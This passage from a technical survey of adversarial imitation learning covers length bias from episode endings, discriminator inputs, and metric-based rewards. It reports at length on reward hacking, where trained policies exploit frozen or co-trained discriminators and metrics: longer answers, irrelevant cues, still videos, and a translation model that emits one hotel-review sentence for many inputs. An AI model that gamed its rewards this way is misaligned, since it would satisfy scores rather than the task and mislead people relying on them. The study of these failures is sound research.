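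### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues trace the problem to how rewards are counted after an episode ends. Most programs add nothing more to the total, which amounts to a reward of zero for every later step. Zero is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one, so this default makes ending an episode bad when the rewards are positive and good when they are negative.

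Discriminator-Actor-Critic learns from the demonstrations how to reward the end of an episode. When an episode ends, the program moves the policy into an artificial "absorbing state", which it never leaves. The program marks this state with an extra number and also adds it to the end of the demonstrations. The discriminator scores the absorbing state like any other, and the value of the last real step includes all the reward that follows it.

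In the example above, suppose every episode now counts for 100 steps and the absorbing state has $D = 0.5$. Under the positive formula, finishing gets a total reward of 69.3 and loitering still gets 22.3. Under the negative formula, finishing gets −69.3 and quitting gets −70.9. Finishing now has the higher total under both formulas.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People provided 600 demonstrations through a virtual-reality headset. The policy failed completely with the positive formula and no absorbing state, but quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations with the correction. Orsini and colleagues later found that the same effect helped the positive formula on tasks where good policies survive longer. It did much better than the other formulas there, but its advantage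 disappeared when absorbing states were added.

The narrow gap between −69.3 and −70.9 points to a weakness. Most of both totals comes from the same absorbing state, which does not record how the episode ended. Jena and colleagues examined this in small grid worlds, some of which end in failure as well as success. They gave each method 1,000 demonstrations and measured how often the trained policies succeeded:

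| Reward | Reach a goal | Fetch a key, then reach a goal | Open the red door out of four | Open the red door, then the blue | Cross a room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| $\log D$, untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

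With the positive formula, episodes always ran to the time limit. With the negative formula and an untrained discriminator, the policy solved the simplest task perfectly, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. When any of four doors ended the episode, the policy headed for the nearest one. Discriminator-Actor-Critic opened the red door 26% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen a door at random.

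These results favour the log-ratio, but its lead over $\log D$ is modest, and each figure comes from only 60 test episodes. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which learned only from fresh experience and may have performed worse than the original. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the same reason for preferring the log-ratio, arguing that both looping and taking a shortcut lose reward when the discriminator is perfect. A builder could presumably combine the two remedies by using the log-ratio and marking each kind of ending separately. If the task allows it, making every episode the same length removes the bias altogether.

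Once length no longer matters, the best formula depends on who gave the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that the log-ratio worked best when the demonstrations came from another trained policy, and $-\log(1-D)$ worked best when they came from people. They suggest that the policy may be unable to match people's behaviour exactly. The divergence behind the log-ratio puts no limit on the penalty for an action the demonstrator never takes, while the one behind $-\log(1-D)$ is bounded. This result is tentative because they had human data for only two tasks. On those tasks, smaller discriminators that learned more slowly also did better, probably because larger ones learned quirks of the individual demonstrations.

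### Searching for a formula

Researchers derived the formulas above from theory. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a formula by trial. They started from known formulas and ran ten rounds. In each round, they gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 20 pairs of formulas with their scores, and it wrote a new formula from each pair. They trained policies with each new formula on a simplified version of Space Invaders, measured how far the policies' behaviour was from the demonstrations, and kept the ten best formulas for the next round. The search produced 200 candidates in total and took three hours.

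The winner, with $x = \log\frac{D}{1-D}$, was

$$r = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big) = \frac{D^3}{D^2+(1-D)^2}.$$

This reward stays between 0 and 1 and drops steeply when $D$ is low. As $D$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it falls by a factor of 21, from 0.25 to 0.012, while GAIL's reward falls by a factor of 3. Chirra and colleagues think it works because it gives almost no reward for steps typical of a random policy, whereas GAIL still rewards them.

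The formula weakens the length bias but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, finishing now earns 2.5 and loitering for 100 steps earns 1.2, so the policy no longer gains by loitering that long. But the reward is still never negative, and loitering for 213 steps would earn more than finishing.

On Space Invaders, policies trained with the new formula were 20% closer to the demonstrations than GAIL's and scored 12.5% higher. Chirra and colleagues then tested the formula on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated robots. It beat the established formulas on all of them except a reaching task, where the log-ratio did better. The advantage over GAIL depended on how they regularised the discriminator, meaning how they kept it from fitting its training data too closely. The new formula did better than GAIL under three of five schemes, and GAIL was slightly ahead with no regularisation.

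Part of the formula's advantage may come from episode length. The robots' episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, but the games could end early, and there the log-ratio and $\log D$ did badly. Chirra and colleagues suggest that the mostly negative rewards from these two formulas taught the policy to end the game. Staying alive is usually part of playing these games well, so a reward that is never negative has an advantage unrelated to imitation. The formula might do worse on tasks that a good policy finishes quickly, which the search did not include. It also lacks a guarantee that the older formulas have, because it does not correspond to a valid divergence between the policy and the demonstrations.

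### What the discriminator receives

A discriminator can penalise only differences that appear in its input, so the policy is free to vary everything else.

GAIL's discriminator takes **a state and an action** as input. This is enough if the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state, because only one policy of this kind produces a given distribution of pairs. But people's choices also depend on what they have just done. Suppose a demonstrator always waits 30 steps and then acts, while the state stays the same. A policy without memory can match the pairs perfectly by acting with probability 1/31 at every step. Its average wait is also 30 steps, but it sometimes acts at once, and about one wait in seven lasts more than 60 steps.

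Video and motion-capture recordings show how a body moved but not the forces that moved it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) therefore trains the discriminator on transitions, each made up of a state and the next state. The policy can then use any action that produces the right movement, including a wasteful one if the state does not record effort. *AMP* (2021) applies this to animated characters that learn from motion clips. It notes that a character may be physically unable to match a human actor's movements exactly, but the reward still worked for a wide range of movements.

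In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, policies did almost as well when the discriminator wasn't shown the actions. Policies trained on human demonstrations did better that way, probably because they had to perform the movements at a different speed from the person, so matching the person's actions exactly was the wrong target.

**Single states.** A discriminator that takes single states as input also doesn't constrain the order of events. If the states are body poses without speeds, it cannot distinguish walking backwards from walking forwards, because both pass through much the same poses.

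A discriminator that receives **a whole output**, such as an entire episode or text, can in principle detect any difference, including one in timing or plot. But each episode then gives the discriminator one training example instead of hundreds, and gives the policy only one score to learn from. When Fu et al. tried this on control tasks, the discriminator overfitted and the policy learned little on all but the simplest task. Damani et al. and Cai et al. judge whole replies, for which large collections of human examples exist. A single score per reply also removes the bias that comes from adding up rewards over steps, although the discriminator may still use length to distinguish replies from the reference data. The discriminator needs the prompt as well as the reply, as does the scoring model behind a likelihood reward.

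## How a policy fools a discriminator

A policy can raise a discriminator's score by making its outputs more like the reference data or by finding outputs that the discriminator misclassifies. Updating the discriminator as the policy changes prevents some of these errors, but co-trained discriminators also fail in other ways.

### Frozen discriminators and longer answers

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method for training a student model from a teacher's answers when the teacher's token probabilities are unavailable. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 user prompts, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

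GAD's discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which turns a prompt and a whole response $y$ into one number, $D(y)$. For a teacher response $y_T$ and a student response $y_S$ to the same prompt, the discriminator minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The loss depends only on the teacher's score minus the student's, and it falls as that difference grows. The student's reward is its own score, $D(y_S)$. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) proves that the best possible $D$ is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, plus a constant for each prompt that GRPO cancels. GAD's reward is therefore the same log-ratio that an ordinary classifier gives, and freezing $D$ has the same drawback as freezing the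 classifier.

Training starts with a warm-up of one epoch (one pass through the data), in which the student learns to predict the teacher's responses and the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. Two epochs of alternating updates follow. For comparison, the researchers gave another student the same warm-up, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two epochs and then froze it. After about 300 steps against the frozen discriminator, this student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher averaged 329 tokens on the main test prompts. Training with the co-trained discriminator stayed stable for thousands of steps.

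A small initial difference in length may explain why the responses grew longer. Students that had only been fine-tuned on the teacher's responses averaged about 320 tokens per response, slightly fewer than the teacher. A discriminator trained on this gap could learn to score longer responses higher, and once frozen it would keep doing so even after the student's responses became longer than the teacher's.

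*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tested this kind of shortcut with a deliberately simple discriminator, trained on 4,000 demonstrations, whose only inputs were a response's length and its scores on five topics. The discriminator's score correlated strongly with length. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the policy's responses grew longer and their lengths moved further from those of the experts' responses. A policy trained with a discriminator that kept learning won 84.2% of direct comparisons against the policy trained with the frozen one.

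GAD's co-trained students also wrote more than the teacher. On the main test prompts, the five students averaged between 372 and 439 tokens after training, compared with 322 to 345 before. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest judge score among those with an acceptable response length, so responses may have grown even longer at other checkpoints. The judge's instructions mentioned level of detail, which could favour longer answers. But human raters preferred GAD's responses too. In almost every comparison with the original or fine-tuned student, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30%.

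### Gradients and scores in image generation

In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and co-trained rewards on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. Their reference data were 13,000 images made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one for each prompt. They trained the frozen reward model to prefer these images to the policy's, so it was effectively a discriminator.

An image generator can learn from a discriminator in two ways. It can use only the score, making several images for a prompt and reinforcing the ones that score highest, as a language model does under GRPO. But because images are continuous, a program can also calculate how the score would change with each part of the image, and pass this gradient back through the generator to adjust its parameters so that its images score higher.

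| Training | Steps | Prompt following (UniGen-Bench) | Aesthetic quality (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | – | 51.84 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
| Frozen reward, gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen reward, gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Frozen reward, score only | 50 | 55.81 | 8.03 |
| Co-trained discriminator, gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Co-trained discriminator, gradient | 800 | 63.38 | 11.17 |
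| Co-trained discriminator, score only | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

With the frozen reward model, reward values rose during training while the independent measures got worse. Ma, Li and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, arguing that 13,000 examples are too few to train a robust reward model. But the co-trained discriminators learned from the same reference images and did much better, so fresh examples of the policy's own output seem to matter at least as much as the number of references. With only 4,000 reference images, the co-trained, score-only version still reached 63.36 on prompt following.

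Gradients make a discriminator's errors easier to exploit, as a rough calculation shows. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. Suppose the discriminator's score responds about equally strongly to each number, rising with some and falling with others. If each number is raised or lowered at random by the same small amount, most of the effects cancel. If the gradient determines which numbers to raise and which to lower, all the effects add up, and the score moves nearly 900 times as far. A person might notice neither change. A policy trained on the score alone, without its gradient, can reinforce such a pattern only if some of its images happen to contain part of it.

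The choice of discriminator mattered more when training used the discriminator's gradients than when it used only its scores. Ma, Li and colleagues tried three pretrained networks: DINOv3, which sees only the image; Qwen3-VL, which also reads the prompt; and FLUX.1-dev itself. With gradients, prompt following was 60.65 for DINOv3, 62.17 for Qwen3-VL and 62.70 for FLUX.1-dev. With scores alone, it was 64.23, 64.75 and 63.33. They suggest that DINOv3 did worst with gradients because it cannot read the prompt and because its limited capacity makes its gradients easier to hack. Its inability to read the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since DINOv3 worked well when it supplied only a score.

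They also optimised HPSv3, a frozen model of human aesthetic preferences, as a reward. With gradients, the HPSv3 score reached 12.21, but prompt following was only 58.50, and the images had oversaturated colours and unnatural fine texture. With the score alone, the HPSv3 score was 12.56 and prompt following was 61.27. Adding a co-trained discriminator raised prompt following to 60.88 with gradients and 64.27 with the score alone. It raised the HPSv3 score to 12.94 with gradients but lowered it to 11.75 with the score alone.

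The co-trained policy that used only scores improved quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, while the version that used gradients was still improving at 2,000. A score doesn't show how to change an image, so the updates are noisier. Ma, Li and colleagues found that a few images far from the starting model could dominate an update despite a KL penalty. They then excluded any image whose estimated divergence was more than two standard deviations above the batch average. With this change, the policy trained for 800 steps without collapsing and reached 65.49 on prompt following.

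A comparison using SigLIP, a separate encoder, tested whether the co-trained policies' images really resembled the reference images. One measure of the distance between the two distributions was 9.60 for fine-tuning, 2.52 for the score-only version after 400 steps and 2.24 for the gradient version after 2,000. The co-trained policies had therefore moved closer to the reference images on a measure that did not come from their discriminators.

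### Irrelevant cues

An up-to-date discriminator may still distinguish the policy's outputs from the reference data by something unrelated to the task, such as the background, the lighting or the recording method. If the policy can control that cue, as it can control length, it earns reward for changing it. Otherwise, its outputs score low whatever it does, and the reward barely reflects how well it performs the task.

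*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied cues outside the policy's control. A simulated robot arm learned to lift a red block from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200, with one point for each step on which the arm had completed the task. When the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task, the score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration, so it could recognise a demonstration without using the arm's behaviour.

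Two tests confirmed this. In the first, the researchers started the policy's training episodes from the same 100 layouts as the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer identified the demonstrations, and performance improved greatly. In the second, they recorded 25 new demonstrations. The discriminator scored the demonstrations it had trained on near 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it was classifying new human behaviour as the policy's. Anyone building such a system can repeat the second test by keeping some reference data out of training.

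The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, clumsy movements distinguish the policy from the demonstrator. As those differences shrink, the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant cues. Żołna and colleagues therefore restarted the policy's training episodes when the discriminator's score stayed high for ten steps, which kept successful behaviour rare among the policy's examples.

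The improved GAIL that failed with the extra blocks already included that measure, so the researchers added a constraint on the discriminator. They took the first ten frames of each episode and penalised the discriminator whenever it could distinguish the demonstrator's frames from the policy's. The arm had done little by then, so the discriminator could distinguish them only by irrelevant cues. With the constraint, the score with the extra blocks rose to about 180. The constraint cannot remove a cue that appears only later, such as the speed at which a particular person moves the arm.

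*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a more general approach of penalising the discriminator for using features whose link to the demonstrations does not hold across different parts of the data. Builders can also remove an obvious difference from the discriminator's training examples. Damani and colleagues used only model outputs that had passed an automatic check, because the discriminator would otherwise have learned mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones.

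Ordinary training statistics may not reveal the problem. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) used GAIL to train a policy for a table-top game in which players steer pegs to hit a ball. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%. These values looked like successful imitation because they were close to the 0.69 loss and 50% accuracy of a discriminator that cannot tell policy data from expert data, but the policy played badly. When the researchers varied the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew. Experts do stay near the ball, but playing well takes more than that. The discriminator may also have separated the policy data from the expert data by the size of the actions alone.

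### Discriminators that are too strong or too weak

A discriminator that perfectly separates the policy's outputs from the reference data gives all those outputs nearly the same score. Under GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, outputs with $D = 0.001$ and $D = 0.002$ earn about 0.001 and 0.002, although the discriminator rates the second as twice as likely to be human. GRPO rescales these small differences, but it also rescales the noise. Under $\log D$, the reward falls without limit as $D$ approaches zero. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) paused a motion-imitation policy, kept training its discriminator, and found that the rewards still varied widely.

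A discriminator is most likely to saturate when the policy starts far from the reference data. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes this happening early in the training of animated characters and robots. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that GAD produced smaller gains than other on-policy methods. It suggests that GAD's discriminator saturated on mathematics problems, where the student began far from the teacher.

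Warm-up reduces the initial gap. In GAD's tests with a 7-billion-parameter student, the full method scored 50.8 on a scale where 50 means parity with the judge's reference answer. The score dropped to 49.7 without the student's warm-up and to 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone, without the discriminator's warm-up. Ma, Li and colleagues found that image generation also needed a warm-up. Without prior fine-tuning, the prompt-following score of their gradient version fell from 63.38 to 55.23, and the score-only version could collapse within about 100 steps.

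A larger discriminator did not help GAD. A 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 50.5. Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with ordinary classification had a similar effect on the smaller student, lowering its score from 48.9 to 47.9.

Some prompts gave little information even in a stable run. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) measured how much GAD's rewards varied among responses to the same prompt. Throughout training, rewards varied very little for about 8.5% of prompts by a strict threshold and about 15% by a looser one. A proposed correction kept the share below 2%.

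If the discriminator is too weak, the policy can find its errors faster than the discriminator corrects them. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one discriminator update per policy update leaves the reward noisy and open to hacking. Its method uses several updates instead, trains the discriminator on older outputs as well as new ones, and caps each token's reward.

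Balancing the policy and the discriminator is sometimes not enough. *TAD* (2026) tried to train a robot policy on a teacher's recorded movements. A set of changes made the discriminator less saturated, with an accuracy of about 78%, but the policy succeeded in only 26.2% of tests, close to its level after fine-tuning. In another run, the researchers replaced the reward with random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42%. A brief peak is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned from its discriminator.

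### Forgotten failures

A co-trained discriminator usually learns from the policy's latest outputs. Once the policy stops making a mistake, that mistake disappears from the discriminator's training data, and the policy may later start making it again.

The log-ratio can strongly reward a failure that is rare in the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher makes up answers to 1% of questions, and a large update cuts the student's rate from 40% to 0.01%. The best discriminator for the new student gives made-up answers a log-ratio of $\log(0.01/0.0001) \approx 4.6$, a strong reward. This is correct in the narrow sense that the student now makes up answers less often than the teacher, but the next update may overshoot and bring the old failure back.

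Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues proposed filling half of each discriminator batch with recent comparisons from a stored pool. If the pool still reflects the student's old 40% rate of made-up answers, they appear in about 20% of the discriminator's student examples. The log-ratio becomes $\log(0.01/0.2) = -3.0$, so the reward discourages them. If the student later stops changing much, the pool fills with responses like its current ones and the optimum is again the teacher's distribution. The student still trains only on fresh responses. Damani and colleagues also mix recent and older outputs when they train their discriminator.

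The pool held 4,096 comparisons, each with a prompt, a teacher response and a student response. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues trained two students, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and compared their method with ordinary GAD using the same number of discriminator examples. Their method scored higher with all three judge models on all four test sets, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. They note that these results are not independent because they share prompts and reference answers.

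They also measured the discriminator's accuracy, which is how often it scored the teacher's response above a fresh student response. An accuracy below 50% means the student was fooling the discriminator more often than not. In one run of 748 updates, accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool, and the lowest values were 41.4% and 46.1% respectively. Average accuracy was about 90% in both cases, so the discriminators could usually recognise the student.

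These results fit the explanation about forgotten failures but do not establish it. The student and discriminator change together, so smoother accuracy could come from either. The pool also covered only the last 16 updates, about 2% of the adversarial phase, so it could not preserve failures the student had abandoned much earlier. The pool's main benefit may be that it stops the reward from swinging with each new batch.

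### Co-training that still collapses

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *CORE* that a co-trained reward can fail almost as badly as a frozen one. They trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, using a reward model that scores latents, the compressed representations that the generator later decodes into video. Scoring latents takes little compute, but nobody sees them during training, so failures are easy to miss.

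The reward model was trained on pairs of better and worse videos, then frozen. With no other safeguard, the generator's videos began to blur by step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. Continuing the generator's ordinary training on real videos alongside the reward slowed the decline, but over 1,000 steps the share of videos with substantial motion still fell from 68.1% to 27.8%, while the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742. At step 500, the reward model gave generated latents an average score of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for real ones. The generator was producing latents outside the range covered by the reward model's training data, where scores were uniformly high.

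Su and colleagues then updated the reward model on the generator's current output. At first the videos improved, and the share with substantial motion reached 89.7% at step 300. By step 750 it had dropped to 19.4%, and the generator was producing nearly still videos. Several automatic quality measures rose during this collapse, because consecutive frames of a still video are very consistent.

The generator's objective was part of the cause. It pushed each generated video towards a fixed score of 0.9, but the reward model separated real and generated videos only weakly and gave both about 0.55. The generator never reached the target, so the objective kept pushing for higher scores. A fixed target also makes little sense with a Bradley–Terry loss, which determines only the differences between scores. Su and colleagues replaced the fixed target with the score of a real video for the same prompt,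 so that the objective has no effect once the generated video scores at least as high as the real one. Generated videos met this condition on 44% of the generator's steps. After 100 further steps from the same checkpoint, 69.4% of videos had substantial motion with the new target, compared with 56.9% with the fixed one.

Their full method, CoRe, makes two more changes. The reward model also learns to rank good real videos above poor real ones:

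$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat{x})-\ell(x^+)}\big) + \tfrac12 \log\!\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the reward model's score, $\hat{x}$ a generated video, $x^+$ a good real video and $x^-$ a poor real one. The second term gives the reward model something to learn about quality even when generated videos look real, and detecting the generator's artefacts does nothing to reduce it. The other change adds a cost for moving a generated video's features away from those of the real video for the same prompt.

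At step 600, 86.7% of CoRe's videos had substantial motion, so it had not collapsed into still videos. The size of the overall improvement is less certain. In the main results, CoRe averaged 84.05 over six quality measures, against the original generator's 81.38. But the appendix lists two runs with the same objective that averaged only about 81.0 and 81.4. In those runs, motion increased but image quality and consistency fell.

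### Reusing a finished reward

Builders may want to save a learned reward and use it to train a new policy, perhaps a larger one. The saved reward may not work even if the original run produced a good policy, because that policy received a different reward at each stage of training, while the new one has to learn everything from the final version.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with rewards learned from preferences between pairs of behaviours. They trained a policy for a simulated running robot alongside its reward model, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Training the original policy for longer, from 1 million up to 8 million steps, improved its performance but made the new policy worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the long runs guided an untrained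 policy poorly because most of its training examples showed good running.

The second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave parts of it very high scores. Some new policies optimized for these scores and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced the falsely high scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The effect of longer training did not appear in another small grid.

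These rewards were learned from comparisons, but a discriminator trained only on recent outputs has a similar gap in its data. By the end of training, that data may not have included the mistakes of an untrained policy for thousands of updates. Even AIRL, which is designed to learn a reusable reward, can learn one that is wrong in situations that training rarely covered.

Later work on repairing hand-written rewards with human feedback had more success. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the repaired rewards mostly still worked when the researchers used them to train new policies. Longer training improved the result in a pandemic-management task, but in a blood-glucose task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. They recommend training a new policy for about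 the same number of steps as they used during the repair.

Builders who need a reusable reward can also do without a discriminator. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes training a diffusion model on demonstrated movements and then freezing it. The program adds noise to the policy's actions, has the frozen model predict that noise, and gives more reward when the prediction is accurate. An accurate prediction indicates that the actions resemble the demonstrations. This reward stays the same throughout training and needs no examples from the policy. But it measures how typical a movement is, so it probably favours the most ordinary movements over the full range that people demonstrated.

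## Rewarding embedding similarity

Developers can use an existing encoder to compare each output with a reference, which lets them fix the reward before training without any examples of the policy's outputs. But encoders learn from ordinary texts and images, and a policy that optimises a similarity score can drift towards outputs very unlike them.

### Ways to measure similarity

BERTScore is a widely used alternative to the cosine between two whole-text embeddings. It compares the texts token by token, using a language model to give each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding text. Precision is the average similarity between each output token and its most similar token in the reference. Recall is the same average computed from each reference token to its best match in the output. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

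Suppose the reference, without its small words, is "storm closed coastal road", and the output is "storm shut road". Let identical words have a similarity of 1 and "shut" and "closed" 0.9, and let the best match for "coastal" be "road", at 0.6. Precision averages 1, 0.9 and 1, while recall averages 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 1. With similar invented values for the other pairs, three outputs compare as follows:

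| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm shut road | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| road | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| storm shut coastal road and harbour | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Precision rewards short, safe outputs, so the single word "road" scores highest. Recall rewards saying more, with no penalty for the invented detail about the harbour. F1 is highest for the accurate summary, but it can still be exploited because many output tokens can match the same reference token. Adding "road road road" to the first output raises its precision without changing its recall, which lifts F1 from 0.919 to 0.926. With a real encoder, the repeated words would have slightly different embeddings, so the gain is possible but not certain.

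Other metrics are trained to predict how a person would rate the output. BLEURT is a network that does this from the output and the reference, and COMET, a metric for translation, also uses the source sentence. Both learn from ratings instead of simply measuring the distance between two vectors, so their scores can reflect anything that went with high ratings in the training data.

CLIPScore compares a caption with an image using CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on captioned images from the web to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The score is 2.5 times the cosine between the two embeddings, or zero if the cosine is negative. It doesn't require a human-written caption for comparison. It rewards words that match the image, even if they don't form a sentence.

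### Translations that suit any reference

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested what happens when translation models optimise such metrics. They first trained models on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs, translating between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They then continued with minimum risk training, which minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{\hat y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat y \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat y, y).$$

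Here $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ its reference translation and $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ a set of candidate translations. The loss $\Delta$ is low when a candidate scores highly on the metric, so minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected reward. For each source sentence, a search procedure found 12 candidates with high probability under the model, and training moved probability towards the ones that scored well.

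For English to German, the metrics had changed as follows when the optimised metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a score went from positive to negative.

| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
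| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

BLEU counts word sequences shared with the reference, so a drop of 100% means that the translations shared almost nothing with it. The model trained on BLEURT had learned to output the same German sentence, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff, for many different English ones. It gave this sentence for 689 of the 3,003 test inputs and a nearly identical one for another 386. BLEURT scored the sentence 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a". BLEURT's average had risen by 15%, so the hotel review scored higher than the model's real translations had.

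BARTScore produced a cruder failure. It scores a translation by the probability that a language model would generate it, so it is a likelihood reward, and the German-to-English model trained on it repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. When BARTScore was the reward, the other metrics fell in all six translation directions, whereas with BLEURT they fell only when the model translated out of English. When the model translated into English, BLEURT peaked within 550 updates and the other metrics held steady.

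Yan and colleagues found no universal translations for BLEU, BERTScore, COMET or UniTE, a learned metric similar to COMET. This is only weak evidence that BERTScore is safe, because the score hardly moved during training and the policy had little chance to exploit it. BLEU fell when COMET or UniTE was the reward, which could mean that the translations kept the meaning in different words, or that the policy had begun to exploit the metric. Comparing metrics can't reveal a flaw that they all share, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

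They trace the hotel sentence to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with phrases such as "The room was clean and comfortable", which makes similar sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's training data also came partly from translation corpora, so they suggest that it learned to score the same sentences leniently. This explains why the policy arrived at a hotel review, but it explains less well why BLEURT rates a hotel review as a match for "123". They did not test the explanation by retraining BLEURT on more balanced data.

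Two remedies worked. The first mixed the BLEURT objective with the ordinary supervised loss on reference translations, at a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on BLEURT. BLEU and BERTScore then stayed stable while the learned metrics improved. The second used an average of metrics as the reward. Averaging BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, and averaging BLEURT with BERTScore also prevented the collapse. The entropy of the model's translations across the test set was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either average it was 11.55 bits, so practically every input had its own translation.

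*Breeding Machine Translations* (2023) reached a similar result using a genetic algorithm rather than a trained policy. The algorithm repeatedly recombines and alters candidate translations and keeps those that score highest. Optimising one metric often lowered scores on the others, and combining several metrics mostly prevented this.

### Why one text can be close to many references

The geometry of embeddings makes universal outputs more likely. The mean direction of several references scores well against all of them, as the earlier calculation showed for a single prompt. Many encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity, and a single mean direction then also scores well against references for different prompts.

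Suppose each ordinary text has a unit-length embedding with a component $\sqrt{c}$ along one shared direction and the rest along its own direction, at right angles to the shared direction and to those of other texts. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of $c$, but a text whose embedding points exactly along the shared direction has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with every reference. If $c$ is 0.6, unrelated texts score 0.6, while the text along the shared direction scores 0.77 on every prompt, which might be higher than the score of a clumsy attempt at the right answer.

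In this example, subtracting the average embedding from every vector before computing cosine similarity removes the shared direction, and with it the central text's advantage. Rescaling the scores so that unrelated texts get about zero doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged and GRPO rescales the rewards anyway.

High-dimensional spaces also contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of an unusually large number of others. The cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.03 in 1,000. A text whose cosine with every reference rises by 0.1 would therefore barely stand out in three dimensions, but in 1,000 it would score higher than nearly all unrelated text on nearly every reference.

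Relevant answers should still score higher than a hub. But the policy must learn relevant answers prompt by prompt, while every prompt in the training set reinforces the hub, so a weak policy may find the hub first. It is unclear how far this explains the hotel sentence, because BLEURT reads both texts together and does not compare two separate vectors. The policy can also exploit a hub only if the encoder assigns a central embedding to some text that the policy can write, which the geometry alone does not guarantee.

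### Newer translation metrics

Later metrics agree better with human ratings, but policies still exploit them. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model with COMET-type metrics as its only quality reward. The reward stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly, and the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they added BLEU to the reward, both scores rose. This is limited evidence of better translation, because BLEU was no longer an independent check once the policy was optimising it.

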